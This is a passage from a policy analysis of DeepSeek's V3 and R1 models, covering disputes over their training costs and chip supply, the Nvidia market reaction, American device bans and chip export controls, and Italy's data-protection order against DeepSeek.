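The $294,000 is in addition to the cost of V3, so the final runs for both models cost $5.87 million in total. This sum also excludes preparation. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, and the table covers only hours on H800s.

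Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, found another omission. DeepSeek improved V3 with outputs from an R1-series model, but the V3 figure excludes the cost of training that model. They called this accounting "myopic" and concluded that V3's true cost was much greater than $6 million. They wrote before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost. If the R1-series model was built on V3's base model and cost about as much as R1, including it would add only 5% to the V3 figure. The experiments that DeepSeek left out would probably add far more.

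### The market reaction

DeepSeek published the V3 figure in December 2024, but investors did not react until Monday, 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, closed down 16.86% that day. Reports put the loss in market value at $589 billion (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, Investing.com, 2025) or $593 billion (*Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*, StratNews Global), and McKenna (2025) rounded it up in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. By any of these counts, it was the largest one-day loss for any company and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW.

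Investors feared that companies had bought, or planned to buy, far more chips than they would need. News reports, such as the AFP story *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) in Fortune, encouraged this view by describing R1 as a low-cost model. StratNews Global repeated DeepSeek's claim that its free assistant ran at a fraction of the cost of existing services. No one outside DeepSeek knew what R1 had cost, so people used the $5.6 million figure for V3. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary published the following week, described that figure as a challenge to assumptions about the resources that frontier AI needs, but called the cost reduction "perceived".

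The popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions compared one training run with everything those companies spend, including research, failed attempts, salaries and the chips that serve their customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America's analysts called the figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments. DeepSeek had disclosed that omission in the same paragraph as the figure.

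### Whether the V3 run could have been that cheap

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the cost of the final run, but Epoch AI found this implausible. V3's training compute depends on the number of parameters it uses for each token, which anyone can confirm from the published weights, and on the amount of training text. Given the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, that compute implies the chips ran at 23% of their maximum. Epoch thought this was unimpressive and that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many GPU-hours, its chips would have run at less than 12% of their maximum.

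The weak point of this check is that outsiders can't verify how much text DeepSeek trained the model on. But even if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, at the same efficiency, pre-training would have cost less than $11 million.

In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reached a similar result using general formulas for training costs. He calculated 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with DeepSeek's 2.8 million. His cost estimate is only $2.9 million because he assumes $10,000 per chip per year, or about $1.14 an hour, mainly for buying the chip. He notes that running costs could add 50% to 100%, bringing the total to $4.4 million to $5.8 million.

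Press's method also gives a rough check on the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens per parameter, or 13.4 trillion for a model of V3's size. DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion is therefore ordinary, but developers often train on more than the rule recommends, so the check can't rule out a larger number.

Estimates of R1's cost varied more. In early 2025 Epoch put it at about $1 million on top of V3's cost, and thought this equally likely to be too high or too low. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a post of 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had deliberately left R1's compute out of the paper because the number would show that it had more chips than its public story suggested. When DeepSeek did publish R1's cost, it was less than a third of Epoch's estimate, and the runs had used a quarter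 as many chips as V3's.

Epoch came fairly close because two of its errors partly cancelled out. Its figure for R1-Zero's arithmetic was about a hundred times too high, but it also assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pre-training, whereas DeepSeek's reported hours imply that they ran at only a few per cent of their maximum. The hours are therefore more than enough for the training DeepSeek describes, and they give no sign that it understated the cost.

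### Whether the cost was surprising

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the V3 figure but argued that it was unremarkable. He had reasons to play it down, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But he also had inside knowledge of what American models cost. He disclosed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the last week of January 2025, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek had compared with V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. On a like-for-like comparison, V3 was therefore several times cheaper than an American rival, but nowhere near a thousand times.

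Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and equated the gap to another twofold difference in cost, so an on-trend V3 would have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than expected only if Sonnet cost more than that.

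The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate. Amodei mentions that his team's 2020 paper estimated that better algorithms produced gains of 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. He thinks progress has sped up since, and the older estimate excludes improvements in hardware and in how efficiently developers use it. Patel and colleagues also put progress in algorithms at fourfold a year. The faster rate is therefore the better guess, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to show that V3 was exactly on trend.

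Amodei offered this as reassurance about America's lead, but an ordinary result weakens the assumption that only a few companies can build frontier AI more than a unique breakthrough would. A secret that nobody else could discover would have added only one capable developer. But if DeepSeek was just the first to reach a cost that the whole industry was approaching, many others could soon afford a model like V3.

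Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. Pilz and colleagues described this as the performance effect in 2023. Amodei therefore expected companies to keep buying more chips, and he called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

### How many chips DeepSeek had, and which ones

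Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave the largest estimates in the dispute. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the two versions Nvidia made for China, the H800 and the H20. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, which used some of them for trading. Other chips ran DeepSeek's models for customers.

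Patel and colleagues presented these numbers as their own estimates and referred readers to SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market for details. They were most confident of a lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Amodei's essay repeats the figure of 50,000 chips and values them at around $1 billion, but it is not a second source for the chip count because he took it from SemiAnalysis. He also warned that the count might be wrong.

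Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding about the type of chip. Amodei had spoken in interviews of 50,000 H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. He corrected himself in the essay. According to SemiAnalysis, the total included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and the rest would mostly have been H20s. The type matters because each came under different American export rules.

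| Chip | Status under American rules | What people claimed about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | High-Flyer bought 10,000 in 2021, before the restrictions | DeepSeek used A100s in preparatory experiments for R1 |
| H800 | legal to sell to China until October 2023 | DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on them; SemiAnalysis estimated about 10,000 |
| H20 | still legal to sell to China in January 2025 | SemiAnalysis reported orders for many more |
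| H100 | never legal to sell to China | SemiAnalysis estimated about 10,000; DeepSeek did not report using any for V3 or R1 |

Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them. Patel and colleagues did not make that claim. They attributed the size of the cluster mainly to the slow pace of the export rules, which gave Chinese companies time to buy chips before each ban. They also described the chips as somewhat spread out over several locations and wrote only that DeepSeek had "access" to them. Some of the H100s could have been outside China, where DeepSeek might have rented them without smuggling.

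In a public statement that Amodei quotes, Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and said DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant". DeepSeek's papers describe the chips it used for particular training runs. Both companies could be right even if DeepSeek also had H100s that it used for something else. Nobody in this exchange published evidence, such as purchase records or inspection results, that would settle whether DeepSeek had them.

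The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have supplied all the reported GPU-hours for V3 and R1 in about 12 days, so the two models did not require a secret supply of chips.

### One ledger

DeepSeek has never disclosed its spending on experiments, which falls between the cost of the final runs and the cost of the hardware. The best available comparison is OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. The 10% is rough because Epoch AI relied on press reports for OpenAI's total spending and on its own estimates for each model. If the same share held for DeepSeek, $5.87 million of final runs would imply a total of around $59 million of computing.

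Staff costs are just as unclear. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and repeated a claim that DeepSeek offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even if every employee earned that much, the payroll would be about $200 million a year, and the real figure was surely much lower. DeepSeek says that V3's pre-training text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. If it also deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as it has been accused of doing, then OpenAI bore some of the cost.

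The ledger below runs from the narrowest count to the broadest.

| What to count | DeepSeek | Basis for DeepSeek's figure | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1 | DeepSeek's own count; Epoch AI and Press support the V3 figure | a few tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Amodei |
| All runs, including experiments | undisclosed; about $59 million at OpenAI's ratio | illustration only | about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, according to Epoch AI |
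| Staff and data | undisclosed; about 150 employees | estimate by Patel and colleagues | none available |
| Hardware owned | $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them | estimate by Patel and colleagues, for chips shared with High-Flyer | two to three times as many chips at the largest companies, as Amodei guessed |

Adding up the rows would count some costs twice, because the $2 an hour in the first row already pays for a share of the hardware in the last. The first and last rows roughly agree. SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion for servers and operation comes to about $51,000 per chip. If that covers four years of continuous use, each GPU-hour costs about $1.45, and more if the chips are sometimes idle. DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 is in the same range. Owning $1.6 billion of servers is therefore compatible with training a model on them for $5.6 million.

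The remaining factual disputes are narrower than the public argument suggested. Outsiders cannot confirm how much text DeepSeek used to train V3, how much it spent on experiments, how many chips it had or whether any were H100s. The amount of text could change the cost of the final training run by a few million dollars. The other unknowns do not affect that cost, but they matter a great deal for what it took to build the company.

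The choice between rows also matters for any law that uses cost to decide whom it covers, as California's vetoed bill did with its $100 million threshold. Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the computing a project uses, including abandoned versions and the training of teacher models, and to require itemized accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out abandoned versions. Neither method would count hardware purchases. DeepSeek would be far below $100 million by the Forum's method and, if OpenAI's ratio applies, probably below it by Casper and colleagues' method too.

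### How many organisations could pay

Many companies, universities and governments could afford the final runs at around $6 million. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did something comparable in 2025, almost a year after R1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. After some further training, the model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for R1, although it did worse on general knowledge.

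Ettinger and colleagues warn against judging the effort by a single dollar figure like DeepSeek's. Their 56 days include crashes and repeated attempts at the later stages, but not the earlier work of developing the recipe, so an organisation with $3 million and no recipe could not have done the same.

Finding the recipe belongs in the second row, and costs a developer in DeepSeek's position tens of millions of dollars or more. Many large companies and most governments can still afford that, as Anderljung and colleagues wrote of frontier models in 2023. Epoch AI observes that when most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek benefited from this when it followed OpenAI into reasoning models, and it helped others do the same by publishing its methods.

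A capable team is harder to buy. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving design in V3. But they also report that DeepSeek recruited only in China, often straight from leading universities, and gave little weight to previous credentials. An organisation would therefore not have to hire from the few American companies that already build frontier models, so the need for a capable team is a weaker limit than proponents of the assumption might have hoped.

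Only the hardware row comes close to supporting the old belief that almost no one can afford to build frontier AI. Few organisations can spend a billion dollars or more on chips, but the one that did so here was a hedge fund, which financed DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no viable business in it. A regulator listing likely frontier developers in 2023 would have had little reason to include the fund.

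An organisation that only wants to repeat V3 and R1 does not need to own that much hardware, since it can rent 2,000 chips for two months. Keeping up with the frontier requires many more chips for experiments and for the next, bigger model. Amodei expected the most advanced systems of 2026 and 2027 to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought R1 came at a "crossover point", when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that an extra million dollars produced large gains and several companies could afford to compete. He expected this period to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

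## The first American response, from device bans to chip controls

DeepSeek had trained V3 with about two thousand chips in two months. No American regulator had authority over the company, but American officials controlled government computers, imports and the sale of American chips. Most of what they did or proposed between January 2025 and the end of 2026 relied on one of those powers.

### Bans on government devices

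The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, moved to block DeepSeek's models in January 2025, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. In March, bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff not to download, view or open any DeepSeek app or website on government devices. Reuters' *U.S. Commerce Department Bureaus Ban China's DeepSeek on Government Devices, Sources Say* (2025) adds that Virginia, Texas and New York had already banned DeepSeek from state devices, and that 21 state attorneys general wanted Congress to pass a law.

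These bans were mainly about data. Two members of the House intelligence committee, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, wrote to state governors that DeepSeek's users were unknowingly giving sensitive information to the Chinese Communist Party. That concern applies to DeepSeek's own app and website, which send whatever the user types to servers in China. People who download R1's weights and run the model on their own computers don't send any data to DeepSeek.

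Gottheimer and LaHood had introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 February. It would have given the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards requiring federal agencies to remove the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service from High-Flyer or a company it owned. The standards would have included exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Agencies could arguably have kept using R1 through an American cloud company. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

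The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, was broader. It would have required the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews the government's technology suppliers, to keep a public list of AI from foreign adversaries. Federal agencies could not have bought or used anything on the list without an exemption. Congress did not pass it as a separate law that year.

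### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had proposed a far more drastic bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) had three main prohibitions.

- Trade: nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property from China, or export it there, starting 180 days after the bill became law.
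- Research: no American person or organisation could do AI research in China or together with a Chinese university, laboratory or company. Organisations faced fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million.
- Investment: after a year, Americans could not own or lend to Chinese AI companies that helped the military or state surveillance, or that had a part in human rights abuses.

The research ban also covered sending information about AI research to a Chinese institution or receiving it from one. Read literally, the ban could have applied to an American professor who emailed comments on a draft paper to a colleague in Beijing. Within two weeks, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie (2025) warned in the Lawfare article *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could hold back American research and weaken the technical lead it was supposed to protect.

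The bill would also have done little about R1. It doesn't define importation, but even if downloading the weights counted, Americans would have had 180 days to do it legally. It also doesn't ban possessing or using a Chinese model, so anyone who already had a copy could have kept sharing it within the country. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed the bill as only introduced.

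### The House Select Committee's report

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the most detailed official American account of DeepSeek, with four findings.

1. DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.
2. DeepSeek covertly manipulates answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
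3. DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation of leading American models to build its own.
4. DeepSeek appears to use advanced Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that the United States now restricts.

The evidence for these findings varies in strength. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that the company stores data in China. The committee relied for the connection to China Mobile on researchers at the security company Feroot, who found links in the code of DeepSeek's login page. It conceded that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". The committee also cited a report that the chatbot changed or suppressed 85% of its responses on politically sensitive topics. Some of this came from a filter on DeepSeek's website that deletes answers, which downloaded copies of the model don't have, and some came from biases in the model itself. The distillation finding rested largely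 on statements by American companies, including DeepSeek's competitor OpenAI.

The committee took the chip counts in its fourth finding from SemiAnalysis, so its report does not independently confirm them. It described DeepSeek's chips as "currently restricted", but by SemiAnalysis's count, only 10,000 of the 60,000 chips, the H100s, had never been legal to sell to China. The committee also cited a case in Singapore, where the authorities charged three people over exports of Nvidia chips that the committee said were destined for DeepSeek. It noted that the Commerce Department was still investigating.

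None of the four findings concerned users misusing R1, for example to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, even though proposals to regulate frontier developers were meant to address that kind of risk.

One of the committee's two broad recommendations was to expand and better enforce export controls and to address the risks of Chinese models. This included restricting the H20, controlling remote access to American chips, paying whistleblowers, requiring some chips to verify their own location, and banning federal purchases of Chinese models. The committee also wanted the Commerce Department to define dangerous models by what they can do, for example "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons", as well as by the number of operations used to train them. Such a definition could have covered R1, whose training compute was below every existing threshold.

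The report's other recommendation was that the government prepare for strategic surprise by tracking Chinese progress, which meant identifying the most important researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks. This implied that the government could not otherwise see enough of China's frontier development. The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the United States' supposed 18-month lead was "closer to three months".

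The committee did propose one duty for developers. Frontier AI companies would have to follow security standards, written by a federal agency, to protect their models from theft and distillation. In practice, these standards would have applied to American companies, the potential victims.

### The bans that became binding

Congress eventually acted through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and banned contractors from using it in their work for the department.

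AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines the banned AI more broadly than the device bill does. The definition covers any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, and AI from companies that High-Flyer funds or holds at least a 20% stake in. A defence contractor therefore can't use R1 on a contract, even if it runs the model on its own servers and sends no data to China. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, or mission-critical functions.

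The ban requires removal only for DeepSeek and High-Flyer. For other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the Secretary need only "consider" issuing guidance. Alibaba's Qwen models, which any contractor could also download, were therefore not automatically banned. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) makes the ban sound broader by describing it as covering AI systems from those four countries generally, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives a similar account.

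Section 6604 of the same law directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, Legis1 reports. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the provisions to the 2019 defence act's ban on Huawei telecommunications equipment, and notes that the new provisions also cover the agencies' contractors.

Civilian agencies came last, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026, effective immediately, but that the public didn't learn of it until 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June as the date of Mullin's letter. The Federal Acquisition Security Council had recommended the order under a 2018 law on supply-chain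 security, so the government did not need the No Adversarial AI Act to ban this one company.

The order also covers products other companies have built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). An American software vendor whose product uses R1 would have to replace the model or lose its civilian federal customers. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request exceptions. Counting from 24 July, that period ended almost a month before the order became public, when many vendors would first have heard of it.

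Mullin again cited mainly data concerns, along with security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and possible malware in the models. MeriTalk reports that the department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns also apply to American models.

By the end of 2026, federal law and orders kept DeepSeek out of nearly all of the federal government but did not stop private companies, universities or individuals from using it.

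### Chip controls before R1

Chip controls were more ambitious because they were meant to determine who could develop frontier AI at all in countries where American safety rules did not apply.

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, had a flaw that DeepSeek benefited from. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections and keeping the calculating speed. According to the House committee, Nvidia had a modified chip ready within a month, and analysts considered the chip nearly as powerful as Nvidia's best. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, was a next-generation chip modified in the same way.

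In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is a chip's processing power divided by its area. The change ended legal sales of the H800. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers could get chips through other countries.

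Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed below the new limits because it has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. But its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Reasoning models produce long answers, which made such a chip more useful just as DeepSeek started to serve R1 to customers.

The Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. Its framework for AI diffusion required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies that were exempt. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost no advanced chips. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national limit. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls*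 (2025) calls this a global rationing system.

The framework also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, but only those of the most advanced closed models. This rule was meant to keep China from obtaining American models, and it could not stop a Chinese company from giving its own weights to Americans.

President Trump's administration abandoned the framework in May 2025. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would later rescind it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older restrictions on China remained. BIS also warned data-centre companies that training a model for a Chinese customer could be a sign of a prohibited military use.

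### The H20, the H200 and rented chips

Policy on sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025, the month of the House report, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. By July the administration was promising to grant those licences. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 is a better chip than the H800, which BIS had banned from sale to China in 2023.

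By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 400 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. But none of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

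Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The October 2023 rule banned exports of the chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, which he compared to Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024.

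BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule, nineteen months after the House committee recommended one. Under the rule's main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The supplier also has to look through intermediaries and parent companies. Authorization is also needed if a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such a customer. The rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November.

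TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s or H200s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the threshold can be compared with DeepSeek's training runs.

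| Run | Chips | TPP | Over the threshold if rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 | 32 million | yes |
| R1-Zero and R1 | 512 | 8 million | no |

A company that already had a base model like V3 could therefore have rented enough chips for R1's training without triggering the rule. A company could even have trained V3 itself below the threshold, since 750 chips would complete the required 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 155 days, or five months instead of two. But the rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent the far larger clusters that Amodei expected frontier models to need.

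Under further requirements described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company, which must instead report monthly. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. In early December,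 members of Congress were trying to add a permanent ban on selling or renting the most advanced chips to China to the next defence bill.

### Whether R1 showed that chip controls fail

People drew opposite conclusions about these controls from R1. Some thought the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up after more than two years of US restrictions on China's access to chips. The House committee came close to this view when it called DeepSeek a warning that China could innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". Others thought R1 showed only that the controls had come too late, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Amodei argued along these lines in January 2025.

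The dates give limited support to the second reading. The simplest explanation for DeepSeek's H800s is that it bought them lawfully before October 2023. R1 is therefore a test of the 2022 rule, which made DeepSeek's work harder but did not prevent the result. R1 provides little evidence about the 2023 rule, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years afterwards.

But the second reading doesn't show that earlier controls would have stopped DeepSeek. The House committee cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million chips for the Chinese market in about a year from March 2024. If controls had blocked 99% of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 would still have been almost five times the number V3 required. Small-scale smuggling or renting could also have supplied enough for V3.

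Chip controls can plausibly limit how many experiments a company runs, how many customers it serves and how large its next model is. They may therefore keep Chinese developers behind the leader, but as training gets cheaper, they are unlikely to deny those developers any particular capability for long.

### What each measure attached to

None of these measures required DeepSeek to address its models' risks, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities, adding safeguards or reporting serious incidents. The bans prohibited government employees and contractors from using its models. The waivers depended on why an agency needed a model and did not require DeepSeek to test it. No measure directly regulated how DeepSeek's app handled private users' data.

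The Commerce Department could have added DeepSeek to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the organisations on it. It had not done so by June 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report based on unnamed sources. But a listing would also have restricted DeepSeek's suppliers. DeepSeek could have complied with every American measure in the table and still released the same model, with the same lack of safeguards.

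| Measure | Who has to comply | Main concern | Status at the last available date |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and agency device bans, 2025 | government users | the app's data | in force |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | government users | the app's data | in committee, July 2026 |
| Hawley's bill | importers, exporters, American researchers and investors | helping Chinese AI | introduced only, August 2026 |
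| House Select Committee report | nobody; recommendations only | data, censorship, distillation and chips | the government adopted parts |
| No Adversarial AI Act | government buyers and users | AI from adversary countries | not passed as a separate law in 2025 |
| Defence act, sections 1532 and 6604 | military and intelligence users and contractors | security of government systems | law since December 2025 |
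| Homeland Security order | civilian agencies, and indirectly their suppliers | data and security flaws | in force since July 2026 |
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | chip sellers | Chinese computing power | in force, with later changes |
| Diffusion framework | sellers of chips and holders of closed weights | computing power and models going abroad | never enforced; the November 2026 rule rescinds it |
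| Interim rule of November 2026 | chip sellers and data centres | rented computing power | issued; publication scheduled for 19 November |

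## The European response under data protection law and the AI Act

American officials had no law that applied to DeepSeek itself, so they restricted its customers and its supply of chips. European regulators had two laws that could apply to the company directly, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the European Union, wherever the company is based. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. On paper, European regulators therefore had the authority over DeepSeek that policies based on the few-developers assumption require.

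### Italy's order against the chatbot

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it sent questions to the two companies that run DeepSeek's chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, and gave them 20 days to answer. According to Garante privacy's press release *IA* (2025), the authority asked what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data DeepSeek used to train its models and, if the company had collected personal data from the web, how it had informed the people concerned.

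The companies behind DeepSeek replied to the Italian regulator within two days but did not answer its main questions. According to the order that followed, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could use the service. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks. The Garante concluded that the companies were offering their service to people in Italy. Under Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR, that is enough for the regulation to apply, even to a company with no office in the EU.

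The authority issued its order the same day and listed these breaches:

- Article 31: the companies had failed to cooperate, since their reply did not clarify how they handled data.
- Articles 12 to 14: the privacy policy was available only in English and left out required information.
- Article 6: the policy did not give the legal basis for each use of the data.
- Chapter III: the missing information made it harder for people to exercise their rights over their data.
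- Article 32: DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards.
- Article 27: DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU.

Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante used it to prohibit DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, starting as soon as the companies received the order. Ignoring the order could lead to fines and, under Italian law, criminal penalties. The authority opened an investigation at the same time, according to the accompanying press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). But the order bound only the two companies and did not require internet providers to block the website, so its effect depended on whether DeepSeek would obey a law that it said did not apply to it.

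DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's consumer regulator. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether the company adequately warned users about hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements generated by a model. The authority accepted commitments from DeepSeek on 16 December 2025, according to GALA's legal blog post *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The company added a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, gave people clearer information before they register, and agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations. The authority closed the case without finding an infringement, as it did in similar cases against the French company Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI.

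DeepSeek had told the Garante in January that it was not in the Italian market, but by the end of the year it was changing its service for Italian users. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but set no verifiable target. The promise is the only commitment so far in the American or European cases that concerns a fault in the models themselves.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

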